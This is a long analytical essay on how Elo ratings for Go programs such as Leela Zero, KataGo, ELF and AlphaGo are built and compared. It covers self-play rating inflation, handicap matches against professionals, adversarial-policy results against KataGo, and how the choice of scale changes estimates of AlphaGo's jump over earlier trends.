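Leela Zero, Pascutto's open-source program, learned from self-play as AlphaGo Zero had, and its website published a rating for each new network. The rating passed 12,000 in August 2018 and later reached about 15,000, while AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 5185. In the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?*, a user asked about the 15,000 rating, and another user guessed that Leela Zero was about as strong as AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind had rated at 4858.

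Part of the difference comes from the zero point. Leela Zero's scale sets random play at 0, while DeepMind's scale rates GNU Go at 431, which would put random play far below zero. Much of the rest comes from the way Leela Zero's ratings accumulated.

### How promotions add up

A new Leela Zero network played about 400 games against the current best network and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them. Its rating was the old network's rating plus the Elo lead implied by the score, so every rating contained the errors of all the matches before it.

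A 55% score corresponds to a difference of 35 Elo points. In chut's thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, jlt calculated that a network exactly as strong as the current one has about one chance in 39 of reaching 55% by luck, so with enough candidates, some equally strong networks will reach it.

The table shows what happens over 100 promotions. In the last row, each new network also exploits a weakness of its predecessor, which gives it ten extra points against that predecessor and none against anyone else. This is the self-play bias that David_Silver described for AlphaGo.

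| True gain per network | Candidates per promotion | Average credit per promotion | Listed gain after 100 promotions | True gain against other opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 41 | 4,100 | 0 |
| 10 points against everyone | 12 | 42 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| 10 against everyone, 10 more against the predecessor | 5 | 44 | 4,400 | 1,000 |

The listed gain is almost the same in all three rows. Every promoted network receives at least 35 points, so when real improvements are small, the rating depends mostly on the number of promotions. The problem is much smaller early in training, because a network that is truly 100 points stronger will nearly always pass, and its listed gain will average about 100 points.

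Without selection, measurement error would distort the ratings far less. The standard error of a 400-game match is about 17 points, and because errors partly cancel, the standard error over 100 matches is only about 170 points. A poster in the chess programming thread *best way to determine elos of a group* proposed reducing this further by testing networks against occasional reference networks instead of their immediate predecessors. In a run of 400 networks, the last one's error would then be about twice the first one's instead of 20 times. Playing fresh games after each promotion would also remove the part of the score due to luck, but not the part due to gains that work only against the predecessor.

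### An unchanged network that gained 1,184 points

Facebook's researchers released ELF OpenGo, their reimplementation of AlphaZero, in 2018. Leela Zero's site repeatedly tested its own networks against the first ELF network and calculated a rating for ELF from each result. ELF's network never changed, so its rating should have stayed roughly the same. Forum users collected these figures:

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's rating | Games won by ELF | ELF's rating |
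|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 5 May | 10,959 | 94% | 11,444 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 16 August | 12,065 | 74% | 12,247 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Between the first and last rows, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,506 points, but ELF's lead over it shrank by only 322, from 468 to 146. Measured against ELF, Leela Zero made about a fifth of the listed progress. A British 4 dan in chut's thread got the same fraction from the results up to 30 July and concluded that the ratings were inflated about fivefold at that stage.

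The network tested on 5 May was rated 229 points higher than the one tested a day earlier, yet did no better against ELF. At the end of July the project moved to a larger network design. The first of these networks in the table was rated 38 points above the best of the smaller ones but scored about 70 points worse against ELF.

The factor of five comes from games against a single opponent, ELF. Bill Spight suggested that Leela Zero's networks had kept shared weaknesses that ELF could exploit. If so, they may have improved more against other players. But Leela Zero also trained on some of ELF's self-play games, which might have helped it against ELF in particular.

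### How KataGo rates its networks

KataGo's public training run also sets random play at 0, but it limits this accumulation by continuing to play rating games between many networks, including very old ones, and recalculating the ratings as results arrive. If lucky early results make a network's rating too high, later games correct it, and the excess isn't passed on to its successors' ratings. One user noticed that a network rated above 13,250 after roughly 2,000 games had dropped to 13,227 after 3,292.

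The site highlights one network as the "strongest confidently-rated". In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's programmer David Wu, who posts as lightvector, explained that the server ignores networks whose rating has a standard error of 100 points or more, then picks the one with the highest rating after subtracting two standard errors. This guards against picking a network whose rating is high only by luck.

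Wu warned against drawing conclusions from the absolute ratings. If new games between beginner-level networks showed that an early stretch of training had gained 2,000 points instead of 2,050, every later rating would fall by 50. Large differences are also sums of many small ones. A lead of 1,150 points means that a network wins three games out of four against networks that win three out of four against others, and so on through six steps. The Elo formula predicts that the network at the top would win 750 games for every loss against the one at the bottom, but nobody has measured this.

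A poster in the same thread gave an example of how arbitrary a rating scale's zero point is. Someone had complained that Goratings rated the best Go players below the best chess players, and Coulom replied, probably as a joke, that he had added 1,000 points to every rating to show that Go players were superior. If the poster remembered correctly, this may explain the shift of about 916 points in 2015.

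By mid-November 2026 the run, which began in November 2020, had produced 958 networks from 106 million training games, plus 2.1 million rating games. In August it switched to transformers, a network design that is stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones, according to KataGo's site, and the top-rated network is now a transformer. The rating games use several hundred playouts per move and pit varied networks against each other to reduce the effect of rock-paper-scissors cycles. The ratings may still be mildly inflated, according to the site, because KataGo networks play only one another.

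The main graph also compares networks at equal playouts instead of equal time, because volunteers' machines differ in speed. This favours large, slow networks. To correct for this, the site suggests counting each doubling of speed as 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that runs half as fast needs a lead of about that size on the graph to be equally strong on the same hardware.

A shared zero point also does little to make KataGo's ratings comparable with Leela Zero's. According to KataGo's history of its training runs, the run that ended in June 2020 was already significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best networks. Yet the later KataGo network, rated 13,227, is about 1,800 points below Leela Zero's 15,000. Leela Zero's rating games used more playouts, 3,200 per move in 2018, but by KataGo's rule of thumb that explains perhaps 350 to 600 points of the gap.

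### Games against professionals

ELF OpenGo can be compared directly with human players because its prototype played four Korean professionals ranked among the world's top 30, winning all 20 games (Facebook AI Research, 2019). This puts the 95% lower bound on its lead over them at 317 Elo points. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record gives an estimated lead of 529. A version retrained from scratch then beat the prototype in 60% of games, which adds 70 points if the lead carries over to human opponents. As with AlphaGo Master's 60 wins, a record without losses sets no upper limit on the lead.

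Handicap games can give one. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap from KataGo in a three-game match. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the third game by 11.5 points.

The conditions favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韓国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns. In the second game he opened with the flying dagger, a complicated corner sequence that had caused problems for programs on CGOS. He aimed to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo fewer chances to catch up.

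The two stones gave Shin a lead of about 18 points, which is consistent with one and a half free moves at 12 points each. 信報 puts Black's winning chance at the start of the third game at 99%, presumably a program's estimate for play at its own level. At that winning chance, the handicap is worth about 800 Elo points, or 530 per free move, which is within the range of 450 to 850 estimated earlier for a stone at AlphaGo's level. A handicap is probably worth less when one side is human and makes more mistakes.

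A 2–1 score puts Shin 120 points ahead after the handicap, with a 95% range from 393 behind to 829 ahead. KataGo's lead in even games then depends on the value of a free move:

| Elo points per free move | Value of the handicap | KataGo's lead over Shin | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 345 | 225 | −484 to 738 |
| 532 | 798 | 678 | −31 to 1,191 |

Both ranges fall short of the 1,500 points that separate AlphaGo Zero from the best human of 2017 on DeepMind's scale. But the match was only three games, and KataGo might have won it with more thinking time. The result is easier to interpret in stones. Two stones were roughly the right handicap under these conditions, far fewer than the eight or nine that Fairbairn got by converting DeepMind's ratings at 200 points per stone.

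### Hobbyists' tests

An Australian 3 dan, xela (2018), in *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*, wanted to know how strong these programs were on a home computer. xela ran them on one machine with a single graphics card, used BayesElo for the ratings and fixed GNU Go at 1500. The table shows some of the ratings after 986 games at one minute per side and 1,310 games at five minutes:

| Program | One minute | Five minutes |
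|---|---|---|
| ELF's network in Leela Zero's software | 3594 | 4556 |
| Leela Zero #157 (15 layers of blocks) | 3550 | 4463 |
| Leela Zero #174 (40 layers of blocks) | 3490 | 4279 |
| Pachi without a neural network | 1817 | 2137 |
| Fuego | 1339 | 1865 |
| GNU Go (anchor) | 1500 | 1500 |

Leela Zero's official ratings put #174 more than 400 points above #157, but in these games #174 was 60 points below at one minute and 184 below at five. #174 is a larger, slower network, so it searches fewer positions in the same time. The official matches gave both sides the same number of playouts, so the official ratings don't reflect this difference in speed. Some of the reversal may also be due to chance, since the error bounds on these two networks' ratings are mostly more than 100 points.

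xela chose 1500 because GNU Go is about 5 kyu, hoping to match European ratings to within a couple of hundred points. This fixes only one point on the scale. By the 2021 European formula, a professional 9 dan is about 1,890 true Elo points above a 5 kyu, which would be 3390 on xela's scale. In European points the distance is only 1,340, which gives 2840. xela concluded that the best programs using a graphics card were already superhuman in five-minute games, and this holds with either figure. At one minute, ELF's network is about 750 points above the lower line but only 200 above the higher one.

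In the thread *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*, Vargo gave Leela Zero #125 four handicap stones against a much newer KataGo. Leela Zero used 3,500 visits a move and KataGo used 1,200, which took about the same time. Leela Zero won 6–4. Because there was no komi, the four stones were worth three and a half free moves, so KataGo was stronger by slightly less than three and a half moves.

On Leela Zero's own scale, #125 was below 10,730 and the best networks reached about 15,000. If KataGo was at least as strong as those networks, three and a half free moves would have to be worth more than 4,200 points, or over 1,200 each. The 99% estimate in Shin's match implies less than half that value per move.

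The test has weaknesses besides having only ten games. gennan, the Dutch member of the European ratings commission, pointed out that Leela Zero trained only with 7.5 komi and has trouble with handicap games. It also misreads ladders, a mistake that KataGo can exploit and a professional would not make. If Leela Zero lost games because of these faults, KataGo's general lead is smaller than the result suggests. Since KataGo's networks train for handicap games, gennan proposed measuring handicaps between versions of KataGo instead. This would avoid both faults, but the test would again compare only versions of one program.

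### An opponent that loses to amateurs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the study whose estimates for AlphaZero varied by 639 points depending on the anchor, found a much larger failure of transitivity. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. In the 2023 version of the paper, the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings they considered superhuman, yet human amateurs could easily beat it.

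The adversary's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 604 Elo points. Adding that lead to any rating for KataGo would make the adversary one of the strongest Go players ever, but its games against amateurs would place it below them.

Suppose KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, KataGo wins 51.5% of its games, the amateur 50% and the adversary 48.5%. Elo ratings fitted to these results put all three within 14 points of one another. The ratings would predict nearly even results for every pair, although one player in each pair wins at least 97% of the games.

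No rating pool described so far would have reliably revealed this weakness. KataGo's own rating games involve only related networks, which can share a weakness that none of them exploits. Professionals could also have played KataGo for years without trying the right moves. KataGo's ratings could still be accurate for its usual opponents despite these losses, but an average over those opponents puts no limit on how badly it can do against a new one.

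In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: extra training on specially constructed positions, which KataGo's developers had already adopted; repeated training against new adversaries; and replacing the usual network with a transformer. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

A rating against the original adversary would therefore have shown a large improvement that disappeared against the next adversary. Including an adversary in the rating pool helps only until programmers train networks against it. KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 does not guarantee safety either, since the transformer in the 2024 study also lost. Rating games between KataGo networks are unlikely to show whether the new ones have the same weakness.

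## How the choice of scale changes the trend line and the size of the jump

For years, people who followed computer Go described its progress as a single rate, usually about one stone a year. Estimates of how far AlphaGo jumped ahead of that trend differ widely. Some of the disagreement comes from the scale, and the rest from the choice of programs, machines and dates.

### One stone a year

An improvement of one stone a year could mean 44, 100 or 139 Elo points a year, depending on the conversion. A Computer Go FAQ had said that programs improved by at most one stone a year, and in February 2002 a user of a computer chess forum asked what that meant in Elo points. Karjalainen (2002), in *Re: Computer Go Resources*, replied with a passage from another FAQ, which set one grade equal to 100 Elo points and gave the stronger player a 69% chance of winning. Those figures don't match, because a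 69% chance corresponds to 139 points. In later European tournament results, one grade equalled only 44 points for players around 10 kyu.

Karjalainen also estimated that the best player, Lee Changho, had more than 3000 European points and the best program barely 1000. At one stone a year from 2002, a program would have closed that gap of 20 grades in 2022, six years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But computer-go.info's method had already put HandTalk at 5 or 6 kyu in 1997. If the best program of 2002 was 5 kyu, or 1600 points, the gap was 14 grades, and the same rate predicts 2016, the year AlphaGo won.

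*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected more data and found a similar rate. In the Ing Foundation's handicap challenges, the record improved by a bit under one stone a year, but unevenly. It went from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't move in another three. The average depends on the dates chosen. Programs gained one stone a year between the 17-stone win in 1991 and the 11-stone win in 1997, but extending the period to the last contest in 2000 lowers the rate to two thirds of a stone. On KGS, the account Zen19 gained close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013.

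These rates include the effect of better hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* describes a 2008 experiment with MoGo, then one of the best programs, and the much weaker FatMan. MoGo started with 64 playouts a move and FatMan with 1,024, which made them about equally strong. The experimenters then kept doubling both numbers. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. If hardware doubled in power every year, hardware alone would have supplied about half of a one-rank gain.

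According to computer-go.info, extra processor power made little difference to Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because they had no good way to use it. Tree search with random playouts changed that, since many processors can share the work. The site's graph of program strength isn't corrected for hardware, which ranges from two-core laptops in November 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs a year later.

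### Grades labelled as Elo points

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put the average gain since the 1970s at 84 Elo points a year. They worked out each program's grade from its opponents' ranks and the handicaps, then converted the grades to Elo with the European Go Federation's table, which gives every amateur grade 100 points. The gain is therefore 0.84 grades a year, close to the old rule.

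The label becomes misleading next to ratings from other scales. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5135 (DeepMind's figure was 5185) and Shin Jinseo's as 3800. The first number comes from DeepMind's scale, and the second is close to Shin's rating on Goratings. In the European table, a professional 9 dan like Shin has 2940 points. If all these numbers were on one scale, Shin would be more than eight grades above his own rank.

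The same paper estimates that ten times the computing power goes with a gain of 246 points, or about two and a half grades. The computing power that Go programs used has roughly doubled every year since 1990, which by this estimate would account for 71 of the 84 points gained per year. That share is probably too high, because algorithms improved over the same years and a regression on computing power alone includes their gains in the effect of hardware.

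Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 49% of the variation in strength. The programs typically lie about 400 points, or four grades, from the fitted line. AlphaGo was also about 400 points ahead of Crazy Stone by the lower conversion, so the line is too imprecise to show whether AlphaGo's jump was unusual.

### One history on three scales

The next table compares the main results from 2006 to 2017. The CGOS ratings come from Yamashita's description of his graph of the highest ratings, except the 2017 figure, which is the rating of the strongest Leela entry mentioned earlier. Other programs may have had higher ratings that year.

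| Period | Best documented KGS rank | CGOS, 19 by 19 | DeepMind's scale | Hardware and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | – | Slow rise | – | CGOS time limit of 20 minutes |
| 2009 | 1 dan | Slow rise | – | Zen's hardware unknown |
| 2010 | 3 dan | Slow rise | – | Zen's hardware unknown |
| 2011 | 5 dan | Slow rise | – | Zen on 26 cores |
| 2012 | 6 dan | Slow rise, then closed | – | Zen on a PC cluster |
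| 2013–2014 | Nothing above 6 dan | Closed | – | – |
| 2015 | 6 dan | Closed | Crazy Stone 1929, AlphaGo Fan 3140 | Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs, AlphaGo on 1,202 CPUs and 176 graphics processors |
| Early 2016 | 7 dan | Big jump during the year | AlphaGo Lee 3739 | Zen on 24 cores, AlphaGo on 48 TPUs, CGOS limit now 15 minutes |
| Late 2016 | 9 dan | See above | – | Zen with four graphics cards |
| 2017 | At the 9 dan ceiling | At least 3764 | AlphaGo Master 4858, AlphaGo Zero 5185 | Both on four TPUs |

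The **KGS** trend line bends twice. In June 2011 a poster in yoyoma's thread on the first 5-dan programs wrote that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years before. Between that milestone and March 2012, programs gained about 1.8 ranks a year. The next rank took until January 2016, or about a quarter of a rank a year. Zen then gained two ranks in eight months, with new networks, graphics cards and a lower handicap limit. The same poster had guessed that better-than-human play was perhaps ten years away. It took less than five, although KGS ranks had almost stopped rising in between.

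The CGOS ratings cannot show when the jump happened, because the server was closed from 2012 to 2015. A high rating in 2016 could reflect one year of rapid progress or four years of steady progress that nobody recorded. Yamashita also used BayesElo ratings only where they existed, and the server's running ratings could differ from these by more than 500 points. A change in the type of rating between two years could therefore move the line up or down by itself.

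On the small board, the same server shows no comparable jump when the new generation of programs arrived. Neural networks may have helped less there because strong programs were already closer to perfect play. Draws, which became possible when the komi changed, also pull the ratings of the best programs closer together.

**DeepMind's scale** has no dated ratings before 2015, so it can't show a bend in the trend around 2012. Silver and colleagues tested older kinds of program, such as GNU Go, but used the versions and machines available in 2015. If we take GNU Go's rating as that of the best programs in 2006, Crazy Stone's 2015 rating was 1,498 points higher, a rough trend of 166 points a year. The start date is a guess, and GNU Go's rating may be more than 200 points too low.

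### Steady progress that looks like acceleration

A program that gains one rank a year improves at a constant speed on a chart of ranks. On a chart of Elo points, it would appear to speed up by about 50% as it moved from the kyu grades into the dan grades, because one KGS rank is worth 148 points for weaker players and 226 for strong ones. The effect is larger under the 2021 European formula, where one grade is worth 57 points at 10 kyu and 162 at 5 dan.

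The effect is large enough to change the whole history of the field. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than the best human by 2017. Suppose the best program was 20 kyu in 1987, 1 dan in 2009 and as strong as a professional 9 dan in 2016:

| Period | Progress | Grades a year | Elo points a year, by the 2021 European formula |
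|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2009 | 20 kyu to 1 dan | 0.9 | 54 |
| 2009–2016 | 1 dan to professional 9 dan | 1.2 | 209 |

Progress sped up by about a third when measured in grades, but became almost four times as fast when measured in Elo points. The 1987 grade is a guess, and the 1 dan of 2009 was a KGS rank, but the two columns would still differ greatly with more accurate figures.

The choice of scale also affects how steady DeepMind's own progress looks. AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points in the five months between the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, then 1,119 in the next ten months or so, before Master's online games. The monthly gain was therefore almost constant, at 119 points and then 112. But DeepMind valued each improvement at three stones, so measured in stones, progress was about half as fast in the second period. Which measure is right depends on how many Elo points a stone is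 worth at Master's level, which DeepMind never measured.

### Counting the jump in years

Jumps become comparable when they are expressed as years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, uses this method. Suppose a technology improved by two units a year and stood at 600 units. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. The project looks for jumps of at least ten years. The same arithmetic works for AlphaGo, although Go is not among the project's 21 case studies.

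The next table divides AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone by different rates of earlier progress. The AlphaGo version with one graphics processor had two seconds a move instead of five. The KGS rows use 230 points per rank.

| Earlier progress | Elo points a year | One graphics processor (252 points) | Single machine (961 points) | Distributed (1,211 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGS, mid-2009 to March 2012 | 418 | 0.6 years | 2.3 years | 2.9 years |
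| One rank a year at 230 points | 230 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| GNU Go in 2006 to Crazy Stone in 2015 | 166 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| One rank a year at 158 points | 158 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| KGS, March 2012 to January 2016 | 60 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 20.2 |

If the trend is one rank a year, the single-machine version was four or six years ahead of it, depending on how many points a rank is worth. That choice changes the answer by a factor of about 1.5, compared with almost five for the choice of hardware and seven for the choice of dates on KGS.

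Mixing scales by accident also has a large effect. The 84 "Elo" points a year from Thompson and colleagues are on the European scale, which uses a different unit from DeepMind's. Dividing DeepMind's 1,211 points by 84 would give 14 years, well above the ten-year threshold.

The method also subtracts the time since the last record. If that record was Zen's 6 dan in March 2012, AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui came more than three and a half years later. Assuming progress of one rank a year and 230 points per rank, the single-machine version would then be only 0.6 years early and the distributed version 1.7 years early. At 158 points per rank, they would be 2.5 and 4.1 years early.

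The size of the jump also depends on when DeepMind published its results. At 230 points a year, the step from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan was worth 5.3 years of progress, and the three later steps were worth 2.6, 4.9 and 1.4 years, so no single step reaches ten years. If DeepMind had published nothing until AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the same progress would have appeared as one step of 14 years, or a jump of about 12 years after subtracting the elapsed time. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the related question of whether there was a sudden jump inside DeepMind or a series of smaller ones that outsiders couldn't see.

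The investment firm ARK Invest estimated that AlphaGo made ten years of progress in one. Its chart plots how often programs lose to professionals on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold reduction in losses takes up the same distance. By this measure, AlphaGo improved more than a hundredfold in one year. Equal distances on such a chart can represent very different Elo gains. A hundredfold cut in the loss rate from 0.04% to 0.0004%, which ARK Invest reports for chess between 1997 and 2006, is a gain of 800 Elo points, while a hundredfold cut from 99% to 0.99% is a gain of about 1,600.

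New hardware can appear as a jump in a well-kept record, as it did in chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, and only one equal to four years, in 2008. That year the association moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so the new machines could account for more than two of the four years. The rest probably came from a new version of the program Rybka, since other rating lists that didn't change hardware also show a jump at that time.

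### Joining two scales at GNU Go

GNU Go 3.7.10 has a rating of 1800 on CGOS, and GNU Go 3.8 has a rating of 431 on DeepMind's scale. The two versions are nearly the same and both played at level 10, so it seems natural to connect the scales by adding 1,369 points to every DeepMind rating.

| Program | DeepMind's rating | Converted to CGOS | Actual CGOS rating, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 431 | 1800 | 1800 |
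| Crazy Stone 2015 | 1929 | 3298 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3140 | 4509 | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 6227 | – |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 6554 | – |
| ELFv2 | – | – | 3686 |
| Highest-rated program | – | – | 4762 |

AlphaGo Zero ends up 1,792 points above the best program on CGOS more than three years later. AlphaGo Fan would be 823 points above ELFv2 and should win more than 99% of their games. But AlphaGo Fan lost two of ten games to Fan Hui, while the ELF OpenGo prototype won all 20 games against much stronger professionals. The CGOS version of ELF may have searched less than the prototype, but this is unlikely to explain the difference.

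Aligning the two scales at their strongest programs doesn't work either. If AlphaGo Zero was as strong as the best CGOS program of January 2021, GNU Go would have a rating of 2223 on DeepMind's scale, almost 300 points above Crazy Stone. If the CGOS program was stronger than AlphaGo Zero, GNU Go's rating would be even higher. Adding the same number to every rating can't align both the weak and the strong programs, because the gap between them differs between the two scales.

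Part of the reason is that the two scales measure this distance using different opponents. CGOS used a changing pool of programs, whose ratings drifted by about 450 points in three years, while DeepMind relied mainly on weakened versions of AlphaGo.

The rating gap between GNU Go and other programs varies from test to test, even for programs close to it in strength. Pachi was 867 points above GNU Go in DeepMind's tournament, but only 317 above it in xela's one-minute games at home and 637 above it in the five-minute games. Fuego was 717 points above GNU Go in DeepMind's tournament, but 161 below it in xela's one-minute games and 365 above it in the five-minute games. The tests used different program versions, hardware and time limits, so a chart that joins scales at GNU Go adds the effects of these differences to every other program's rating.

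### Was the jump large on every scale?

In a passage quoted by Issawiki, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He thought the technical steps leading to AlphaGo would not have looked like smooth progress on a graph of playing strength.

The evidence for a large gap between AlphaGo and other programs doesn't depend on any single scale. AlphaGo usually beat Crazy Stone even when giving it a four-stone handicap. Games against people also suggest a large gap. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap only a month before DolBaram needed a six-stone handicap to beat a stronger professional.

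The size of the gap on equal hardware is much less certain. Besides testing AlphaGo with fewer graphics processors, Silver and colleagues varied the number of parallel search threads on a machine with eight graphics processors:

| Search threads | AlphaGo's rating | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2203 | – |
| 2 | 2393 | 190 |
| 4 | 2564 | 171 |
| 8 | 2665 | 101 |
| 16 | 2778 | 113 |
| 32 | 2867 | 89 |

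The gains are in the same range as those in the 2008 experiment with MoGo and FatMan, and they also tend to shrink. AlphaGo gained 664 points from one thread to 32, without any change to its networks. A trend line could therefore show AlphaGo slightly or far ahead of Crazy Stone, depending on which version of AlphaGo it includes.

Hardware alone can't explain the lead, though. Without its neural networks, AlphaGo was rated 1457 on a machine with 48 CPUs, 472 points below Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs. The networks allowed AlphaGo to play better by using graphics processors, much as tree search had allowed programs to play better by using more CPUs after 2006. Because AlphaGo needed both the networks and the hardware, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between them.

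Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the machines running Go programs peaked twice, first in 2008, when MoGo's team used supercomputers, and again when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. MoGo's supercomputers didn't produce a jump comparable to AlphaGo's, which is further evidence that better methods mattered.

DeepMind also put in more work than earlier developers. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* notes that individuals or pairs developed most of the well-known Go programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, while the first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. The earlier trend was based on small projects, so it couldn't predict what would happen when a large company joined in. This doesn't change the size of AlphaGo's lead, but it makes the trend a poor guide to how surprising the lead was.

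Yudkowsky's claim holds up for the strongest programs that the public could see in 2015 and 2016. It is weaker for progress on equal hardware, and the ratings can't support a precise number of years. The choice of scale matters less than the hardware and the dates, as long as all the numbers come from the same scale.

Grace's 2020 estimate avoids Elo conversions by recording when programs pass human milestones. By this measure, programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. Grace places the end of that period in 2017 because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May and a version announced in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace argues that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half. This assumes transitivity, but 11% is such a low threshold that a large error in the ratings would not change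 the date.

### Making a trend line comparable

A better history would start with one rating pool containing programs from every period. Archived versions would play each other under the same rules and time limits, and each program would face opponents strong enough to beat it sometimes. GNU Go and AlphaGo Zero are 4,754 points apart on DeepMind's scale, so covering that distance would take around 25 programs if neighbours were about 200 points apart. With 400 games between each pair of neighbours, the standard error would be about 20 points for each gap and about 100 points over the whole distance.

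That calculation assumes that Elo gaps add up. To test this, programs should also play opponents two or three places away and programs from unrelated families. If the direct results disagree with the sum of the smaller gaps, the chart should show a wider error range. Handicap games between programs close in strength would also measure how many Elo points a stone is worth at each level, so the chart would not have to use one value from GNU Go to AlphaGo.

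New programs need to share a rating list with old ones for years. When the chess rating list CEGT changed in early 2012, its top programs all fell by around 200 points. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* concluded that the drop wasn't real, because the programs available in 2011 hadn't become weaker. On CGOS, where programmers had disconnected many old programs, it was much harder to separate a change in the scale from a change in strength.

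Accounting for hardware requires two trend lines, one showing the best result on any machine available that year and the other keeping the machine and thinking time fixed. Thompson and colleagues mention a chess study that found a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 home computer. A similar test for Go would run a modern KataGo network on the 32 CPUs that Crazy Stone used in 2015, and run Crazy Stone on a newer machine. The results would show how much of the improvement came from software, although a fixed machine without graphics processors would put neural networks at a disadvantage.

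Each point on the chart also needs an error range, a date and the program's exact version and settings. The trend line needs an error range too, including how much its slope changes when the first or last program is left out. Some of this work may no longer be possible, because old programs can be hard to run again, as Coulom found with Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo has never been available for outsiders to test.
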